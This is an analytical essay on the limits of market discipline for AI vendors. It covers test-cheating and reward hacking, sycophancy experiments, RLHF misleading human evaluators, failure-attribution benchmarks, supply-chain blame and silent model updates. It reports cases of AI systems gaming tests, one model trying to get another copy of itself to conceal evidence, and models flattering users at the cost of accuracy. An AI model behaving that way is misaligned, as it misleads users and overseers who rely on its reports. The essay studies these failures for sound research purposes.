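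When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, or a day and a half of work. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of work. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. Its researchers could read the model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary customers can't, and a buyer who missed the cheating would have thought the model far more capable than it had shown.

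### What changes as the systems improve

More capable systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for buyers to catch. A client who can spot a memo that gets her name wrong is much less likely to spot a flawed reading of an obscure statute, and her lawyer may miss it too if the system reasons better than he does.

The evidence on whether stronger models game tests less is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had a gap. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tests that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

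These results are compatible. A stronger model is more likely to do a task honestly if it can, but if it can't, it may be better at finding a way around the tests. The result in practice depends on what buyers ask for, and they tend to give more capable agents longer and harder jobs, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest gaps.

As an AI system improves, buyers also have less reason to check its work. Suppose a serious error in a memo costs the lawyer $50,000, a check catches 80% of such errors, and the four hours she spends checking are worth $800. If 5% of memos contain a serious error, a check prevents an average loss of $2,000 and is worth doing. If the vendor reduces the rate to 1%, a check prevents an average loss of only $400, and she sensibly stops. She is better off, but she now learns of the remaining errors only if something else exposes them.

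METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for METR and OpenAI to catch. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection, especially since OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

AI can also make checking cheaper. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $5 a memo, catches half of the serious errors and wrongly flags one sound memo in ten. If the lawyer spends four hours on every memo it flags, checking costs her about $88 per memo on average, including the reviewer's fee. At the 1% error rate, this prevents an average loss of $250 per memo, so the reviewer is worth using on every memo. She had stopped checking and would have noticed none of these errors, but with the reviewer she notices half.

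Firms have adopted AI code reviewers quickly. UA.News reports that by March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used AI for some code review, and that AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. These figures don't measure how accurate the reviews were. A reviewer can leave many comments about style and miss a security hole, and one built on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same errors the agent does.

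More checking may also achieve less across an economy than it does for one buyer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as chasing a test score. The agents also care about the firm's profits, which limits how much capacity they divert. When every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which weakens that limit and cancels part of the benefit. Pinter still finds that shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off.

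A buyer who relies on an AI reviewer must be able to judge the reviewer. She can do this without judging every memo herself if she plants errors in sound memos and counts how many the reviewer finds. If it finds nine out of ten, she knows how well it catches errors she could think of, but not how well it catches others.

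## AI products that shape the judgement of the people who rate them

Unlike a car, an AI product that answers questions can influence how its user judges its performance, because the text she is judging can also persuade her that it is right. If she checks a legal memo only by reading it, she may accept a confident memo more readily than one that expresses doubt, regardless of which one cites the right cases. So when a vendor keeps the changes that users approve of, some of those changes may only make answers more agreeable or more convincing.

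Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Whether it pays depends on how often users find out. Suppose a user describes a plan that rests on a mistake. A candid assistant corrects her, and she approves of its answer with probability p. An agreeable assistant endorses the plan, and she approves with the higher probability q, unless she discovers the mistake, which happens with probability n. The agreeable assistant earns more approval if

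q × (1 − n) > p

With p at 0.6 and q at 0.8, the agreeable assistant wins unless she discovers at least a quarter of such mistakes. The timing of the vendor's request for her opinion also matters. If she rates the answer seconds after reading it, n is close to zero and the agreeable assistant wins. If she decides at the end of the month whether to renew, n has had time to rise.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

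In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

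OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same measure that training had just raised. No evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. Willison (2025), commenting on the account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule those testers.

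OpenAI's rollout of the new model began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case supports both sceptics and optimists about buyer choice. User ratings helped cause the fault and then helped the update pass testing. But OpenAI reversed the update in about three days, without a regulator or a lawsuit. It attributes the reversal to its monitoring of early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that the update also met a public backlash. It is hard to say how much the complaints contributed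 to the reversal, and OpenAI does not mention losing subscribers in its account.

Users could rate individual replies highly and still complain about the update without contradicting themselves. A user may feel that praise for one question is earned and press thumbs-up, but be embarrassed when every question gets the same praise, especially once she learns that strangers are getting it too. Complaints could therefore reflect a pattern that no single rating contained. But the pattern was blatant, and a milder version of the update might have passed the A/B tests without drawing a public backlash. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, which amounts to trusting its own judgement over its customers' ratings.

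### How much agreement people want

Several experiments have measured what users prefer, including two by Cheng and colleagues. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either sided with the writer or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

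In both experiments, participants who got the supportive responses rated them 9% higher in quality, said they were 13% more likely to use the system again, and trusted it 6–9% more. The supportive responses also left them more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they were about as likely as the other group to describe their AI in terms such as "objective" and "fair", and users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to complain about it.

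The alternative in these experiments was an AI that told people they had behaved badly, so the results show only that people prefer support to reproach. A neutral system might have done just as well. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 500 American adults discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. When asked which version they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective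 advice.

The preference for the affirming version persisted over three weeks of use. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 participants to 12 conversations with one of the three versions, or to no AI. The topics invited bad decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. The group with the affirming version found its conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and felt better understood as the weeks went by. It also ended up slightly less satisfied with its real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). These participants mostly learned from repeated use that the product was pleasant, although buyers are supposed to learn the quality of an experience good that way.

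These were conversations about people's own lives, where accuracy is hard to define. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured it separately. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable. On general-knowledge questions with no user pushing for an answer, all four scored 53–54%. The versions differed sharply when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer:

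| Version | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. The accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. Participants also trusted the accurate version less than the one without special instructions.

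The study measured accuracy on a different task, so nobody in it knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The instructions changed the system's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how it corrected them more than being corrected. If so, a vendor could fix the problem by making its system more tactful. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so these users had little to gain from a more candid assistant.

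The best evidence that competition will not push vendors into ever more flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,510 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Many of the tasks had money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, and in others to one with extra instructions to make them feel confident in that leaning.

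Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they give no sign that participants wanted more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the researchers found no significant rise in this tendency since 2024.

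The experiments are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's products and then levels off. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the model without special instructions, which was already quite sycophantic, and the two agreeable versions. The supportive AI that Cheng and colleagues used endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, so their study in effect compared current products with a more critical AI. A vendor that goes well past the preferred level may get complaints, as OpenAI did, and one that tries to be much more candid than its rivals may also lose approval. If so, buyer choice would keep products about as sycophantic as they are now, without pushing them towards accuracy.

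That level of sycophancy may do little harm in many tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot favoured users' first leanings but, on average, moved their decisions away from them. It also reduced errors in tasks that had a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected such a chatbot to make people's choices more extreme. Presumably the chatbot told people things they had overlooked, and this information outweighed the flattery. The more sycophantic version made people more certain of their answers but reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

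### When approval is the training target

Vendors use approval both to decide what to release and to train their models, and this training could teach a model to win approval without being right. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

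*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the story answers, depending on the reward model, and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. Evaluators accepted wrong story answers 24.1 points more often and wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run but failed harder ones.

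Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story, so training could not teach the model to answer correctly, and it would be unsurprising if the model learned to sound convincing instead. When they repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and the full text, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the effect that Wen and colleagues had reported disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the restricted information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

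Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback can reward misleading answers and has done so in real products. Their corrected experiment suggests this is less likely when the judge can see the evidence, because the judge can then reward correct answers, and giving them may be the easiest way for a model to score well. The original reward model could not see most of the story, like a client who reads a legal memo but none of the cases. The comparison has limits, because when they hid most of the story again but kept the newer model, that model learned very little and did not become more misleading.

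### Leaderboards and AI judges

Buyers can also consult public leaderboards, which let them compare vendors without trying every product themselves. One example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors submit a question, see answers from two models and pick the better one. One of the reward models in these experiments learned from its votes. Voters rate single answers, usually without much checking, so their votes have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings. Collecting a million votes measures more precisely what people like at first sight, without showing how often they were wrong.

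A vendor can tune for a leaderboard by training on its votes. This is not always harmful, since the accuracy gain in the corrected story experiment came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. A vendor can also enter many versions and publish only the best score. If it tests ten equally good versions, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level. A rival that enters one version gets no such bonus. The leaderboard can remove the bonus by scoring the winner again on fresh votes or by publishing every result, but neither fix stops voters from favouring agreeable answers.

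A buyer could instead ask an AI system which product is better, or let it make the purchase. But if she reveals what she hopes to hear, that system may be sycophantic too. Naveed and Fain compared the feedback a model gave on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. When the user said she really liked the work, the model without special instructions gave more positive feedback than it did without the remark in 94.7% of the cases where the feedback differed. When she said she really disliked it, the figure was 2.2%. The remarks also swayed the version told to be accurate, for which the figures were 65.2% and 7.1%. A manager who says she is leaning towards one vendor and asks for an assessment will probably be told that she has chosen well.

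Researchers who use AI judges take precautions that buyers could copy. Naveed and Fain had each pair of responses judged twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a judge may favour whichever it reads first. Conlon and Schwardmann gave their judge a list of specific points to look for in each conversation, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human assistants. Hiding the brand names and the buyer's own preference from the judge probably also helps.

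An AI purchaser that reads only product descriptions resembles the reward model that never saw the story. In the simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues, sellers' models invented product features, so a purchaser relying on the listings could favour the seller whose model invented the most. A purchaser that can test each product on a hundred sample jobs with known answers is much harder to fool. It could also run these tests far more cheaply than a person, so letting an AI choose may strengthen buyers as long as it tests what it buys.

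### Users who notice

Some people detect flattery without help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Users described detecting flattery by proposing ideas they knew were bad, asking Claude or Gemini the same question, and rephrasing a question to see whether the answer reversed. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup suggested weak business logic and found that it approved of everything.

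People often responded in ways that cost OpenAI nothing. Some wrote custom instructions telling the model to challenge them, and others learned to skip the compliments. Some moved to a rival such as Grok, and some stopped using AI for anything personal. Noshin and colleagues do not estimate how many left. They searched for particular words, a rough way to measure sentiment, and found positive and negative sentiment each in just under 10% of the discussions. Several of the positive comments came from people who were isolated or in distress and valued the reassurance.

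With custom instructions, a vendor can keep reassurance as the default and still retain users who want criticism, because they can ask for it. But the users most likely to change the default already suspect a problem, and those misled by flattery will probably leave it alone.

Professionals who pay for AI may care more about accuracy, because their mistakes can cost them money. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study asked for AI help more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and they tended to ask for it on tasks where they later found it useful. That fits Dario Amodei's view that business customers pay for reliability. But none of the experiments tested directly whether paying professionals care more about accuracy, because the participants were volunteers on a paid survey site who paid nothing for the AI. Even in a company, employees may judge a tool by how pleasant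 it is while managers judge it by its results, and the vendor will respond to whichever group decides on the renewal.

### More persuasive models

Greater persuasiveness could work for or against buyers. A persuasive assistant can explain a correction so well that the user accepts it gladly, which raises p in the formula at the start of this section. It can also make bad advice more welcome, which raises q. Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and q from 0.8 to 0.9. The candid assistant now wins if the user discovers more than about 17% of the mistakes in her plans, down from 25%. If nothing else changed, greater persuasiveness would therefore help the candid assistant.

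But a user who finds the answer convincing may also stop looking for mistakes. If she used to find 30% of them and now finds 10%, the agreeable assistant, which used to lose, wins by 81% approval to 75%. The outcome depends on whether persuasion reduces how many mistakes she finds by more than it improves how she takes bad news. None of these experiments measured that, and the result probably varies by use.

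So far, newer models seem to have won users mainly by being more useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and chose it again 5.6 percentage points more often. GPT-5.2 was, if anything, better at moving people away from their initial leaning.

An assistant's persuasiveness matters less when users can see whether it was right, as when a program crashes. But someone who asks whether to leave her husband or sue her employer will see only the results of the choice she makes, not those of the alternative. If the assistant encouraged her and things went badly, it can also help her find reasons to believe the advice was right.

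## Tracing a failure to the company that caused it

Even a buyer who can see that an AI product has failed may not know which company to stop buying from, because several companies may have supplied parts of it. In the formula for a vendor's incentive to take care, *a* is the chance that the buyer blames the right company.

### One wrong refund

Suppose a passenger cancels a $600 ticket through an airline's booking agent. The fare rules allow a refund of only $80 in taxes, but the agent pays back the full $600. The airline bought the agent from a software company, the application vendor. That company rents a model through a cloud host and connects it to a ticket database run by yet another company. The airline notices the $520 overpayment when it checks its accounts. Any layer of the deployment stack could have contributed to it:

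| Layer | What could have gone wrong | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It had the right rule and the right ticket details but misread the rule | The application vendor has the text that went in and came out |
| Host | It ran a compressed copy of the model that makes more mistakes | The host |
| System prompt | An instruction to settle complaints quickly outweighed the fare rules | The application vendor |
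| Tool | The ticket database listed the ticket as refundable | The database company, though the application vendor has the reply |
| Retrieved data | The agent looked up a refund policy that the airline had withdrawn | The airline has the documents, and the application vendor has a record of which one the agent used |
| Permissions | The agent could pay refunds of up to $1,000 without approval | The airline |

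Hosts compress models by storing their parameters with fewer digits, which makes the models cheaper to run but can make them less accurate. Several layers may also have failed together. A high refund limit can't cause a wrong refund on its own, but a lower limit would have stopped this one.

According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), failures like this are generally hard to trace because different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so the output alone does not identify its source. One system's output also often becomes another's input, which hides the source further.

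The airline has only the conversation, the payment and its own settings. Any company in the chain can add standing instructions that change how the model behaves, but *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each company can see only the instructions it added. Asking the agent for an explanation doesn't help much. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. The confession that PocketOS's coding agent wrote after deleting the company's database is therefore weak evidence about which layer failed.

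### How often investigators find the cause

Researchers have tested how well an investigator can find the cause of a failure from the records. Agent-level attribution means naming the component responsible, and step-level attribution means naming the exact action that caused the failure.

Researchers define the cause of a failure differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest decisive error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent misstates the fare rule, and a checking agent from another company approves the refund anyway. Under the 2025 definition, the agent that misstated the rule is at fault. Under the 2026 definition,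 the checker is at fault, because it was supposed to catch such mistakes and could still have stopped the payment. Which company loses the airline's business could therefore depend on the definition the airline uses.

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, in which several agents with different roles worked together on questions that often required searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the causes, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the causes from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, the method that was best at naming agents did worse than random guessing at naming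 steps.

The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input, such as its instructions and tool results. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably settle at least 21% of the 184 cases from such logs. For instance, if the agent in the refund example reported that the ticket was refundable, an output-only log would not show whether that came from the database.

The TraceElephant benchmark uses 220 failed runs with complete records to measure how much the missing information matters. An AI investigator with the full records named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. When an investigator with full records could also rerun the system from a suspect step to test its theory, step accuracy rose to 33.3%, but agent accuracy barely changed. In all these tests, the investigator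 knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, but with full records, it named the right agent 59.1% of the time.

Newer models are much better at tracing failures. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Who&When logs. The models found the right step in 43–52% of the shorter logs and 25–39% of the longer ones, compared with about 26% and 14% in Zhang and colleagues' best results. They named the right agent 57–82% of the time. The scores for the longer logs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, so they probably come from only 28 logs, and luck may account for part of the improvement there.

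An "agent" in these benchmarks is a component, not a company. If one company supplied all the agents, blaming the wrong one would not matter to the buyer. But if the agent that caused the failure combines one company's model with another company's prompt, she can identify that agent and still not know which company to stop buying from.

If these accuracies carried over to companies, they would weaken a vendor's incentive only moderately. In the earlier example, the coding assistant's vendor would pay up to $19.60 a month for care when its customer correctly traced 90% of the failures she noticed. If she traced 66% correctly, the limit would be about $15.40, and at 54%, about $13. But these figures assume that she investigates every failure. Half an hour of an expert's time may be worth spending on a $520 overpayment, but not on a wrong seat assignment. If she investigates only one failure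 in 20 and traces 66% of those correctly, the limit falls to about 94 cents.

### Who takes the blame instead

A buyer who doesn't investigate will probably blame the company she knows, which is the airline for a passenger and the application vendor for the airline. Or she may blame the whole industry, as Jer Crane of PocketOS did, and then careful vendors lose sales too. Either way, a host that compressed the model too far may lose nothing.

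Misplaced blame also reduces what the visible vendor will spend on its own work. Suppose the coding vendor's suppliers cause failures that add 10 percentage points to the customer's monthly chance of leaving, however careful the vendor is. Because the vendor may lose her anyway, the most it will spend falls from $19.60 to about $11.65.

However, a vendor that takes the blame for its suppliers has a strong reason to choose good ones. In this example the customer is worth about $90 to the vendor, but would be worth about $151 if its suppliers never failed. The vendor can also find the cause more easily than she can, because it holds more of the logs and can look for patterns in failures across many customers. To decide which supplier to replace, it needs to know which one fails most often. In the Who&When study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often in one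 system, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

So buyers may not need to trace failures themselves if each company in the chain polices the next. This breaks down when a company cannot see far enough along the chain, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the accountability horizon in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. A company may know its direct suppliers without knowing who supplies them. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the paper shows that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable for an algorithm's conclusion. Outsiders know little more, because researchers have done little to document which companies supply which others, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

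Reed and colleagues explain why a company at the end of the chain may not learn of risks that arose earlier. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also exist only when the companies' layers are combined. For example, the airline's refund limit may be sensible for an agent that asks a person about unusual cases, and the vendor's prompt may be sensible for an agent that can't pay out large sums. If each company assumes that the other's layer will catch mistakes, neither will find a fault in its own.

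### When every part passes its own test

An employer may use one company's software to extract information from job applications and another's to rank the applicants, then set its own threshold for who gets an interview. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that each part can look unbiased on its own while the whole system discriminates.

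A common American test for discrimination is the four-fifths rule, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups of applicants each follow a bell curve, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The ranking vendor tests its product by selecting the top half of applicants, which includes about 54% of one group and 46% of the other. The ratio is 85%, so the product passes. An employer with many more applicants than jobs then interviews only the top 5%. It selects about 6.0% of one group and 4.0% of the other, a ratio of about 66%, so the system fails. The employer can say that it applied the same threshold to everyone, and the vendor can say that its ranking passed the test.

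Sharma and Molamohammadi use the term "attribution convolution" for cases where an investigator has found discrimination but no party can identify the cause, because each sees only its own part of the system. They add that the party legally required to fix the problem often lacks the technical means to do so. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, but it lets vendors refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. An employer that can't tell whether the vendor's ranking or its own threshold is at fault has little reason to pay the high cost of switching.

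This study reviewed earlier research and regulations without testing any hiring systems, so it shows how attribution can fail but not how often it does.

### What buyers can do

A buyer can sometimes find the cause by changing one layer at a time and repeating the failed task. The airline could remove the withdrawn policy from its documents, or switch to another model if the application allows it. It would have to repeat the task many times, because a model may give different answers to the same request. If the agent pays the wrong refund in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance of 20 correct runs in a row even if the change made no difference. The airline would need 44 correct runs in a row to bring that chance below 1%.

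This method has an advantage over the benchmarks because a buyer choosing between products only needs to know which replacement works. Suppose a better model would notice that the refund policy was out of date. Switching to it would stop the wrong refunds and gain its vendor a customer, even though the original fault was in the airline's documents. That is useful market pressure, but the outdated policy would remain and could mislead the next agent. The airline also can't change every layer itself, since it probably doesn't control the system prompt or the host.

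Regression tests, in which a company reruns a fixed set of tasks whenever something changes, can catch a fault before it costs money. If the agent handled 200 sample cancellations correctly last week and gets 15 wrong after the ticket database is updated, the update is probably the cause. But the airline has to know that the database changed, and suppliers sometimes update their part of the system without telling anyone.

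The airline can also insist on better records when it signs the contract. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging which version of the system made each decision, the settings it used, when vendors made updates and any manual overrides. They also want contracts to say who will fix a fault, how quickly and at whose expense, and who is liable when the parts fail only in combination. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the logs should include each component's inputs as well as its outputs. An airline can probably demand all this from an application vendor that wants its business, but a small company paying by credit card has to accept the standard terms.

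The simplest answer is to buy the whole stack from one vendor, which then has no supplier to blame. Many large vendors already sell the model, the hosting and the application together. But Hopkins and colleagues note that model providers who bundle tools and services can lock customers in, since an application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another. A single vendor raises a, the chance that the buyer blames the right company, but may lower s, the chance that she then leaves. If a rises from 0.54 to 1 and s falls from 0.5 to 0.25, their product falls from 0.27 to 0.25, and the vendor has slightly less reason to be careful. The vendor can still blame the airline's refund limit.

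### Longer tasks and more agents

As agents take on longer tasks, a mistake may cause no visible damage until much later. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the error that caused the failure. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the price of one night's lodging for the price of two. Later steps checked the plan and corrected a separate mistake in the budget, but the wrong price remained to the end.

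Using the same model throughout, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that five existing methods identified the right step in 30–36% of the Who&When runs but 3–13% of the longer runs. They warn that the two sets contain different kinds of tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap. Their own method found the right step 24.1% of the time and the right role 51.1% of the time. Always blaming the role that failed most often in each type of task would have identified the right role 40.3% of the time.

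Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that early mistakes are harder to trace. In one of their systems, where a central agent directs several specialists, the investigator found 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run but only 8% of those that came early.

People also struggle with long runs. When two annotators labelled the same run in the longer benchmark, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and the same role 66.1% of the time. In 38.1% of these comparisons, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements and discarded cases that stayed ambiguous. A vendor that wanted to dispute the blame for a failed run could probably find an expert who honestly disagreed with the buyer's expert.

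Better search helps AI models trace failures. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, a 2026 analysis of 50 failures with very long logs, a method that kept the investigating model searching raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1. Investigation is also becoming cheaper. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses the records of agents handing work to one another to pick out the relevant steps. On the Who&When and LongRCA runs, its method was only about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, but it processed 66–90% less text. Lower costs may matter more than accuracy here, because they let buyers investigate failures they would otherwise ignore.

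All of these tools depend on someone having a complete log. An agent that can recruit other agents while it works may bring in one from a company the buyer has never heard of, and that company may keep its own records or none. An agent can also harm people who have no contract with anyone in its supply chain. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not know for days whose agents had attacked it.

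## Model turnover and silent updates

Even when a buyer catches a failure and traces it to the right vendor, repeated dealings discipline that vendor only if the failure helps her predict how the next product she is offered will behave. A restaurant that served a bad meal in March probably has the same cook in April. An AI vendor may have replaced its model by then, so a customer who left in March has good reason to try again, and one who was satisfied has less reason to expect the same quality.

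The vendor has less reason to be careful if lost customers come back. In the earlier example, the coding assistant's vendor would pay up to $32.40 a month for care, because a customer who left never came back. Suppose instead that every lost customer returns after R months to try the next model. The vendor then loses only R payments, and the most it will pay for care becomes

k ≤ m × L × (d + d² + … + d^R)

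As before, m is the monthly margin, L is the chance that carelessness loses the customer, and d is the value today of a dollar received next month. The limit is about $23.25 if a new model comes out once a year and $8.78 if one comes out every three months.

### What a reputation attaches to

These figures assume that customers judge each model from scratch, which is reasonable if they attach reputations to model versions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have followed. Opus 4.6 therefore had about two months to earn a reputation before its successor came out.

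Product names last longer than individual models. Anthropic has sold Claude Code since early 2025, and a programmer who likes it may keep that opinion through several models. But the product combines a model with a system prompt, tools and default settings, and Anthropic can change any of them.

A company's name outlasts its models, but buyers can learn little from it about whether next month's assistant will delete a file. They may learn more about how thoroughly the company tests its products, whether it admits faults and how fast it repairs them. These habits probably change more slowly than models do, so buyers can still hold a vendor to account if they treat each release as evidence about the company.

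Frequent releases help a buyer tell careful vendors from careless ones. Suppose a careful vendor botches one release in ten and a careless one botches half. She can't learn much from a single release. After six, a careful vendor has an 89% chance of having botched at most one, and a careless vendor has an 11% chance. A vendor that releases a model every two months gives her this evidence within a year, whereas one that releases annually takes six years. But she can use the evidence only if she knows when each change happened.

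### Names that stay the same while the product changes

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that buyers can request by name. An alias is a name that the vendor can switch from one snapshot to another. A silent update changes a system's behaviour without any public disclosure linking the change to a named version and a date. A new system prompt, safety filter or rule for routing requests can change the behaviour even if the model stays the same.

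The Chinese company DeepSeek listed ten releases under the alias deepseek-chat in its release notes over nineteen months, so the updates were not silent. But software that requested deepseek-chat received each new model automatically, whether or not anyone had read the notes.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose changes after release. The companies earned an average of 44.4% of the available points, with scores from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere. All nine put version numbers or dates in model names, but only five document a way to request a version that will not change, and only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias points to. Eight keep a changelog, but these changelogs record new models and prices much more consistently than changes in behaviour. Seven also run a chatbot, and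 none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

A buyer might look at a vendor's published safety tests instead of relying on her own experience. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one the company tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, describes a model called gpt-5-main, while buyers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't say whether the two are the same. Certificates have the same weakness if they remain valid after the tested version is replaced.

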